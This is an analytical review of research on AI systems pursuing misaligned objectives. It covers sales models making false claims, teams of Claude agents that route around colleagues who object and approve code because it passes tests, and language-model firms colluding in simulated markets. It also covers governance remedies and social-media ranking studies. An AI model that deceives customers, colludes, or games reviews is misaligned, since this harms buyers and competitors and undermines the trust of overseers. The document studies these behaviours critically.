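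El and Zou tested whether real people agree with the simulated customers. Thirty-eight participants read pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by Llama after training with text feedback, and chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. El and Zou calculate that a result this far from an even split would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00016). This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent when many shared a participant or a product.

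The test shows that training made the pitches more attractive to people, but not that false claims were the reason, and most of the gain probably had another source. The probe flagged only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches. If these had won every contest instead of half, they would have accounted for 1.3 points of the roughly 6-point gain in win rate. A seller could therefore remove the flagged pitches and keep most of the advantage. "Bargain" is a misleading word for this, at least in sales, because the model did not need the dishonesty to succeed.

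A seller would still need a reason to look for false claims. In a real market, buyers can return the wrong product, complain or sue, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims that the personas could not detect. AI providers can also impose rules. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

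In El and Zou's experiment, two drafts by the same model compete, and the model learns from the winner once. El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, but the experiment has no rivals who respond to one another. It therefore leaves open whether the dishonesty would keep growing if several companies repeatedly retrained their models against each other.

### One consultant or a whole firm

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents. Shen and colleagues call such a team an AI organisation if its agents have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments use its model Claude Opus 4.1.

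The researchers built a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns email each other, and a communications director writes the final proposal. Its ten assignments resemble cases in which American agencies have imposed penalties. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent in 18 months. Its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinance their loans and pay late fees. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discrimination in this kind of lending.

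Several language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics questions came from Claude's constitution, so the ethics score measures how closely a proposal follows the developer's behaviour specification. Shen and colleagues do not claim to measure ethics more broadly. To make the comparison fairer, they also gave the single agent a list of the consultancy's roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

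The software team had a project manager who divided the work and programmers who approved each other's code. Its first task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The researchers assigned false articles more views on average, so the two aims conflicted. Its second task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Neither task needed a judge, because the researchers could run the finished program and count the false articles or missed cases.

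In the consultancy, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than organisations on ethics, but lower on business value. The ethics gap was partly because single agents refused the assignment more often, and a refusal gets almost full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to make a social media company grow, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

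Refusals also affect the claim that organisations are more effective. The business rubric measures whether a proposal solves the client's problem instead of switching to a more ethical one, so an agent that turns down a harmful request scores badly by design. In the lending task, one of the single agents refused to target vulnerable people and suggested fairer loans and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business.

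Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The researchers told them to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The language models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap in the human ratings is smaller but still large, and it remained after the researchers removed 14 refusals. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study did not measure how much raters would disagree.

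### How careful agents produce a harmful plan

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and identified two main causes. One is that dividing up the work hides the ethical problem. An agent assigned to project revenue or search the web sees only its own part of the assignment and has little reason to ask whether the bank should be doing this at all. An agent working alone reads the whole request and usually considers the ethics explicitly.

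The other cause is that the organisation works around agents who object. When some agents refused to contribute, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them, so the agent who collected the work received material mainly from those who had agreed to help.

A simplified calculation shows how much a team's rule for handling objections can matter. Suppose a team has eight agents, each of which independently refuses a certain request half the time. If the team can proceed as long as any agent is willing, it turns down the request only when all eight refuse, which happens one time in 256. If a single refusal stops the work, the team proceeds only one time in 256. The difference would be smaller in practice, because copies of the same model tend to object to the same things.

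Helpfulness towards colleagues had a similar effect. Agents who saw an ethical problem in someone else's suggestion often added a caveat and left the suggestion in. In the lending task, one organisation proposed finding profitable customers by looking for postcodes with household incomes below $45,000. In response to ethical concerns within the team, it added a plan to document the business reasons in case regulators asked, which made the proposal easier to defend but no less harmful. The proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

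The software tasks produced a different kind of failure. In one attempt at the news recommender, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. The resulting list was 88 per cent misinformation and attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 20 per cent and 2.7 million for a list produced by a single agent. The instructions called for at least 5 million views and less than 5 per cent misinformation, and neither list met either target.

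That code looks more like a mistake than a decision to put profit first. It raised views because the researchers had made false articles popular. In Korinek and Balwit's terms it is a failure of direct alignment, since the instructions clearly included keeping misinformation low. The lending proposal is closer to a failure of social alignment, because it gave the client much of what it wanted at the borrowers' expense. Clearer handovers between agents might prevent the mistake in the recommender, but they would not help with the lending proposal and could even make such proposals more effective.

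### Why colleagues did not catch it

The software team already had a form of review, because the programmers had to approve each other's work, but this review often failed. In another attempt at the recommender, an agent with no instructions about misinformation designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and accept the work if it passed. The review had become a proxy objective, because it was easier to check whether the work passed the tests than whether it did what the task required.

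The paper lists among its contributions experiments showing that simple review does not close the gap, but its evidence for this is a set of transcripts in which review failed. It reports no controlled comparison of teams with and without a reviewer, and it leaves tests of monitors and organisation-wide limits to future work. The examples therefore show that review can fail, but not how much it helps or whether a reviewer with the power to stop a project would do better.

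Shen and colleagues also tested other changes to the organisation by generating 90 consultancies that differed in hierarchy, size, roles and who could email whom. They told some of the agents to ignore ethics. Structure had little effect on the trade-off between business and ethics, though hierarchies and organisations in which everyone communicated through a central agent scored slightly worse on both. The instruction to ignore ethics mattered more. Organisations with a larger share of agents without this instruction scored higher on ethics and lower on business. Mixed teams never achieved the best available combinations of the two scores, and adding a few agents who ignored ethics lowered the ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value.

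The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises the study as showing that only the choice of model meaningfully improves ethics. This is right about changes to the organisation chart, but the experiment did not vary the rules for handling objections, such as whether one agent could veto a proposal. Because the teams bypassed agents that refused, these rules are the obvious thing to vary next.

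### Newer models and other companies' models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how much scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed when an organisation took the place of a single agent.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
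| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | Not significantly different from Opus 4.1 | Not significantly different from Opus 4.1 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between organisations and single agents almost disappeared in two of the three kinds of task. The organisations' business advantage disappeared too, so much of it had probably come from doing what a single agent would not. In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between single agents and teams stayed about the same.

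Anthropic's published tests of Opus 4.5 covered tasks with email, so Shen and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gave the model extra alignment training for work as an agent. If they are right, training individual models can make teams safer. But even with Opus 4.5, consultancies occasionally wrote very unethical proposals on two assignments, one about a car plant in Detroit and the other about influencing voters.

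The other models gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in a team, so an organisation could not lower them much. A rubric based on Anthropic's constitution may also suit Anthropic's models better. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were more effective than organisations, often because agents in a team failed to send emails in the right format.

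Because of these differences, the revised paper has "can be" in its title and claims only that the gap exists for some models in some realistic situations. The earlier version, listed by the machine learning conference ICLR as *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reports the pattern across all settings. The newest model in the revised paper dates from November 2025, and neither this experiment nor El and Zou's appears to have been independently replicated.

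### Aligned parts and misaligned wholes

Even if newer models do better, the results for Opus 4.1 show that a team can behave badly when each of its members would behave well alone. They also give some experimental support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions can drift away from human interests while their individual AI systems appear aligned, although a simulated consultancy is very different from an economy.

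One could object that the members were not really aligned, since the communications director, an AI agent, wrote the harmful proposal itself. Perhaps Opus 4.1 behaves worse when it has a narrow role and receives a lot of other agents' work by email. Researchers could test this by giving a single agent the same emails and asking it to write the proposal. If it wrote something equally harmful, the problem would be how the model responds to its circumstances, and developers could train against it. If it refused, the interaction between agents would be the more likely cause. In either case, testing the model alone would not be enough for a company deciding whether to use such a team.

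The experiment also has no human comparison group. The assignments come from cases in which real companies allegedly broke the law, so human organisations produce similar plans. Shen and colleagues show that an organisation of Opus 4.1 agents behaves worse than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but they don't test whether it behaves worse than a human consultancy.

Related work has found the same problem in other settings. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated how opinions spread among AI agents and found that conformity could push groups of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. The cause there was social influence, and the agents had no division of labour. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over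 to groups, though incidents lack the controlled comparison of an experiment.

According to Anthropic's post about the study, the vast majority of AI safety research has examined single agents. Developers can test a model before releasing it, but they cannot test every team of agents their customers will build. The company that assembles a team is better placed to test it, but it also profits when the team puts the client's goals first.

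## Experiments that change the rules around language models

A company that profits from its AI agents may not want to restrain them, so outsiders may have to. A regulator could require companies to include a list of forbidden conduct in their agents' instructions. It could instead make misconduct unprofitable, for example with fines. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market where language models ran the competing firms. The written ban made little difference on average, while the fines had a large effect on the measured outcomes.

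### A market with two firms

The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each make products A and B, and the price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units on sale. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Neither can make more than 100 units per round.

If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's output, the market reaches its Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the usual benchmark for competition between a few firms. The firms can earn more by dividing the market, with each making only the product it can make more cheaply and charging a monopoly price. Firm 1 could then add 200 to its profit in a single round by also making 20 units of B, but firm 2 might respond by making A. If both firms expect such a response, they can keep the market divided without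 communicating.

| | Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Specialisation | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot–Nash | 46.7, 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Full division | 60, 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| Lopsided overproduction | 80, 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The last two columns show the measures Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to detect division. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their average. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if the firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. The researchers calculated how far each measure exceeded its Cournot–Nash level and sorted the runs into five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion)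 to 4 (severe).

### A ban and an enforced rulebook

In every condition, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The first condition had no governance. In the second, which they call "constitutional", the prompt also prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions. The researchers caution readers not to confuse this prompt with Constitutional AI, in which developers use written principles to train a model.

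The third condition added a published rulebook, called a governance graph. It listed a firm's possible standings and the events that move it between them. Each round, a simple program checked for high concentration, strong specialisation, output changes in the same direction, and outputs that stayed suspiciously similar. A firm that triggered these checks received a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit that could reduce the fine by one level. Both firms received notices explaining their standing and how to recover it.

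The rulebook should deter collusion if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least the extra profit from colluding. In the example, a firm earns 356 more per round under full division than under competition. The lowest fine would take 630 of the firm's 1,800, so a firm that cares only about profit should stop colluding if it expects this fine in more than about 56 per cent of rounds.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with two firms. Both firms used the same model in three of the six pairings and different models in the other three. Each pairing had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

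| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above Cournot–Nash | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above Cournot–Nash (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The rulebook lowered the average tier by 1.28, with a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 0.3 if the runs are independent. Runs with the same models may resemble each other, so the researchers also compared each of the six combinations as a whole. All six improved, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs. The effect of the ban is less certain, and could plausibly range from a reduction in severe collusion of 20 percentage points to an increase of 9. Grok's average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with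 the ban, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The threat alone was not enough, since 81 of the 90 runs with the rulebook led to at least one warning or penalty. There were 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

### Did customers benefit?

The monitor looked for specialisation and concentration, which were also the measures of success. The notices told firms to "diversify across commodities". The experiment therefore shows that the firms' behaviour changed on these measures, but not whether the fines or the advice caused the change. A test of the same notices without fines would help to separate the two effects. The researchers tried several versions of the rulebook before the final runs but describe no similar search for a better-worded ban.

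Customers can be better off in a more specialised market. In an earlier study of the same kind of market, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that language models often overproduced and settled on lopsided outputs of about 80 and 5 units. If both firms produce these amounts in the example, the price is 57.5, lower than under Cournot–Nash competition, and each firm makes mostly what it can make cheaply. Yet the specialisation measure alone would put this market in the severe tier.

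The pooled results don't include prices, and the profit figures don't show whether the ungoverned firms overcharged. These firms had a "profit excess" of 26.6, but this appears to compare their profit over a whole run with the Cournot–Nash profit for a single round. Their combined profit averaged 79,829 per run, about the same as 28 rounds of ordinary competition, so they earned more than competing firms would have only if a run had fewer than 28 rounds. The models received a rolling history of 30 rounds, which suggests that runs were longer. The ungoverned firms may therefore have divided the market without overcharging anyone.

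### Prices, penalties and prompts

Experiments in which firms set prices avoid this difficulty because overcharging is easy to see. Calvano and colleagues (2020) gave the standard early demonstration that simple learning algorithms can reach collusive prices in simulation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found the same with language models, and small changes in the prompt had large effects. When they inserted worries about a price war into the models' notes and reran the market from that point, prices rose. This suggests that the prospect of retaliation by rivals helped keep the models' prices high.

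*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated part of that study with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested several remedies. Two firms set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. One version of the prompt told the model to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try aggressive options and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

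| | Average price, profit-protecting prompt | Average price, exploratory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning about monitoring | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 |

The penalty grew with the size of the overcharge and how long it lasted. Garra did not tell the models how the penalty worked, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they knew about it. They saw only that high prices earned them less. This supports the idea behind the rulebook, because the penalty lowered prices without any advice to the models on how to behave. But changing the prompt lowered the price more than the penalty did. Each result is an average of only seven runs, all with one model.

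Garra also added a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. Both models' prices then fell below the new competitive price, which Garra calculates as 1.38. New competitors can therefore work as well as penalties, but a regulator cannot easily create them.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that instructions had a much stronger effect. Two GPT-5-mini agents with long-term profit goals set prices 57 per cent above the competitive level. When the researchers told them to avoid collusion, prices fell to 29 per cent below it. The written ban in the Cournot experiment had failed with the same model. But the markets and the wording differed, and this study had only five runs per condition, so the results don't settle whether such instructions work in general. The model also did not reliably find the competitive price,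 since agents whose goal was only immediate profit set prices 29 per cent too low without any instruction about collusion.

Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to give such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check whether they did. Even if the instruction works, an institution may therefore have to make firms use it.

Their main experiments, with versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1, changed the market itself. Two patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could not see its rival's past prices. It rose to 36 per cent with three sellers but fell to 3 per cent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly reduced the markup, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices.

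### Can the environment secure alignment?

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the theory, argues that developers cannot secure alignment through training alone. Models may acquire unintended goals and break safety rules that get in the way of those goals. Agents that behave well alone may collude once they interact. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose complementing training with monitoring, sanctions and rewards in the environment where agents act, so that compliance is each agent's best choice.

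The Cournot experiment bears mainly on the last of these problems. Its models pursued profit as instructed and had no known hidden goals. The experiment therefore shows what an institution can do, under favorable conditions, with agents whose objectives are already understood.

One of these conditions was a monitor that could see the relevant conduct. The researchers knew how much each firm produced, and could calculate the competitive outcome because they had set costs and demand. Garra's penalty relied on the same knowledge. A real regulator would have to estimate these things, and firms might coordinate in ways it did not monitor. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for collusion by checking whether agents enforce it, instead of inferring it from market outcomes. It also cites a finding by Lee and Park that monitoring models' written reasoning misses collusion.

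The rule-maker also has to pursue the right goal. The monitor in the Cournot experiment could have punished firms for dividing the market even when customers were paying less. Measured specialisation is a proxy objective, and an institution can optimise the wrong objective just as an AI system can.

Agents may also write poor rules if they govern themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on with rules that an outside optimiser developed. Ten groups of agents deliberated about a shared fund, and none chose to let members pay to punish each other. Nine wrote administrative penalties into their rules, but the simulation had nobody to apply them. The outside optimiser did adopt enforcement.

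Finally, the agents have to respond to penalties as intended, which is itself a matter of objective specification. A fine works on a model that maximises profit after fines, but it may not work on one that pursues market share or has learned some other goal. Pierucci and colleagues describe a game-playing system trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. It learned to run to the right, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Fining that system in coins would not change its behaviour. Their first reason for distrusting training is therefore also a reason to doubt fines, because a regulator cannot choose an effective penalty without knowing what goal the agent pursues.

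Suspension depends less on the agent's goals, because a suspended firm cannot produce and so cannot collude. But it works only if the institution controls the agent's access to the market.

### When agents have to punish each other

Experiments on shared resources give further reason to doubt that models will respond to sanctions as people do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and let them contribute to a common fund. They multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally within each group. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to the contributor, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

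Each round, the agents could choose a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A member paid one token to punish another by three. In an earlier experiment with people, most participants eventually joined such a group, and contributions averaged 18.3 tokens. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B averaged 18.7, but almost entirely by giving rewards. The people had punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

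OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens. It chose the group with sanctions 28 per cent of the time, often explaining that it could earn more by letting others contribute. An institution that agents can avoid may therefore fail to reach the agents that most need it. In the single run with o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, agents joined the group with sanctions more often and contributed 12.6 tokens, but they ended up with an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

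In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes play a similar game for ten rounds. People usually contribute less as such games go on, but models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them. Teo concludes that the models choose a strategy for the type of game and do not update it between rounds. If so, punishment in one round would do little to change behaviour in the next.

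*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested eight sets of rules in a barter market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one good and needed two others. In any trade, an agent could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen gradually added 16 agents that always cheated, and measured the total benefit to the average honest agent over 200 rounds.

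| Rules | Benefit to honest agents |
|---|---|
| Optional mediator | 1,556 |
| Choice of trading partners | 1,352 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

The rulebook in the third row is adapted from the Cournot experiment, and it did only 7 per cent better than communication alone. Ng and Shen ran each condition once, so this difference could easily be due to chance. When they later attacked the mediator system with agents given simple instructions to sabotage the market, the benefit rose by 14 per cent.

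The paper attributes the failure of costly punishment to each agent leaving the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished anyone, the results should have resembled those from communication alone. Instead, honest agents were already doing much worse in the first 50 rounds, before any cheaters arrived, so the punishments themselves may have caused some of the damage.

If both traders handed a deal to the mediator, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. It didn't rely on fear of punishment and was free to use. Contracts also offered protection, but agents had to propose, review and sign them, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. According to Ng and Shen's summary, *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, found both contracts and mediators effective in simpler games. The effort a rule requires may therefore matter as much as the protection it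 offers.

Ng and Shen also cite a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that when contracts are incomplete, no set of rules can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and what would be best for the group. Agents that also value the group's welfare can close it. Huang and colleagues created such agents by prompting them to maximise the group's welfare.

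## Observations of ranking, pricing and chat systems in use

Companies choose the goals of the systems they deploy and the rules of the market, as researchers do in a laboratory, but they rarely publish these choices in full. When a deployed system does harm, outsiders have to infer from its behaviour whether the company specified the objective badly, whether the company's own goal conflicts with other people's interests, or both.

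### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Some systems in use closely resemble Mark's recommendation system. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined which tweets such a ranking selects. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order.

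Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side. The figures for the chronological feed were 52 and 38 per cent. After reading the algorithm's choices, users also felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and effects below about 0.2 usually count as small.)

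The survey also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. They rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted. Twitter had therefore specified the objective badly if it was trying to satisfy its users, but the objective worked if the aim was to hold their attention.

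To simulate a remedy, Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per user according to what the user said they wanted to see. The new feed contained less anger and partisan hostility, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People apparently mind some hostility much less when it targets their opponents, so a feed that follows their wishes more closely can still harm relations between the two groups.

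The researchers avoided much of this problem by favoring tweets without hostility when a user rated several tweets equally. Because this only broke ties, it served users' stated wishes equally well, and it greatly reduced hostile content. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of those for engagement, so the results might differ on a real platform.

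### Switching the algorithm off and on

A feed with more angry posts does not necessarily leave people more hostile a month later. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested this by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers had predicted that the change would reduce polarisation.

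CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that the change made uncivil posts, which were about 3.2 per cent of Facebook feeds, 43 per cent less common. It made content from untrustworthy sources, which was about 2.6 per cent of Facebook feeds, 68.8 per cent more common. The researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement about issues, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one.

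Three related experiments also found no detectable effect on polarisation. One, a study of about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports one that removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

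Meta paid for the research and handled the personal data. It didn't pay the academics and had no right to approve their findings, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. The timing is a more serious problem. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that Meta had introduced some of its most aggressive measures against extreme posts before the election. She added that thousands of users had by then joined very large groups, whose posts would also have filled a chronological feed.

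A later experiment on X supports Haugen's second point. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

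Switching it on moved people's views to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no similar effect, even though that comparison included three times as many people.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds if they switched back to chronological order. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off an algorithm therefore doesn't undo its earlier effects. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological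 feed may differ from others in ways the survey missed. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which agrees with Meta's results.

### Ranking for something other than engagement

A chronological feed removes the ranking without replacing it with a better one. Several newer experiments tested alternatives with browser extensions that re-ordered people's feeds without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had a language model score political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes down the feed for one group of users and inserted extra posts of this kind for another.

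*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings, including three that won a competition among researchers, on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 election. One ranking moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down. Another added news from 95 credible sources with different political leanings. The table shows the results of the experiments that didn't depend on a platform's cooperation. Degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party.

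| Change | Users in the study | Length | Feelings about the parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No change detected | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | Same study | 7 weeks | No change detected | No significant change |
| Fewer hostile political posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1,256 | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | No significant change |
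| More hostile political posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | Same study | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder | No significant change |
| Five new rankings combined (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Daily time down 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, up 19 on X |

These effects are small but politically meaningful if they last. Stray and colleagues calculate that a change of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. The polarisation result is one of three significant findings among ten planned outcomes, and it is significant at the usual 5 per cent level but not the stricter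 1 per cent level. The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, though, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change that also covered phones might have a larger effect.

The results for X matter to the question of cause because, if a ranking designed by outsiders reduces polarisation and increases time on X, the existing ranking was not the best available even for keeping users there. That would contradict the common assumption that platforms have already tuned their rankings to keep users as long as possible, so that any improvement for society must cost them money. Northwestern University (2026) reports another encouraging result, from a two-month test of a ranking that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often. The ranking reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

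Other evidence suggests that platform companies' interests conflict with the public's. ProMarket (2025) describes an experiment in which an extension hid toxic posts and comments from some of 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks in 2022. The users whose feeds were filtered spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and wrote posts that were less toxic. A company that removed this content would therefore help the public but lose some revenue. Users' interests can also conflict with society's. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, mainly with one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes.

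Feeds seem to have both problems, in proportions that vary by platform and type of content. A browser extension helps only the people who install it, so a remedy for other users depends on the platform.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The objective of pricing software is clearer. A company buys it to earn more, and customers lose if it succeeds by weakening competition. Simulated firms run by language models can reach collusive prices, but real markets differ from simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations.

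The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from each station's pricing record. They looked for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change in the pattern, such as a station starting to change its prices much more often. Most of the breaks occurred around 2017, when the software became widely available, which makes the inference plausible, though the method will have misclassified some stations.

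A second difficulty was that stations choose whether to adopt the software. An owner might buy it when a new housing estate brings in more customers, for example, and the station's margins might then rise even if the software did nothing. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which affect many stations at once and are less likely to reflect conditions on a particular street.

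In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations that had competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, the results were:

| Stations using the software | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | Up 28 per cent |

A margin of 10 cents a litre would rise to 12.8 cents if both stations adopted the software. Stations without competitors saw no effect, which suggests that the software raised margins by softening competition, for instance by learning that a rival would quickly match any price cut. If it had raised them by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

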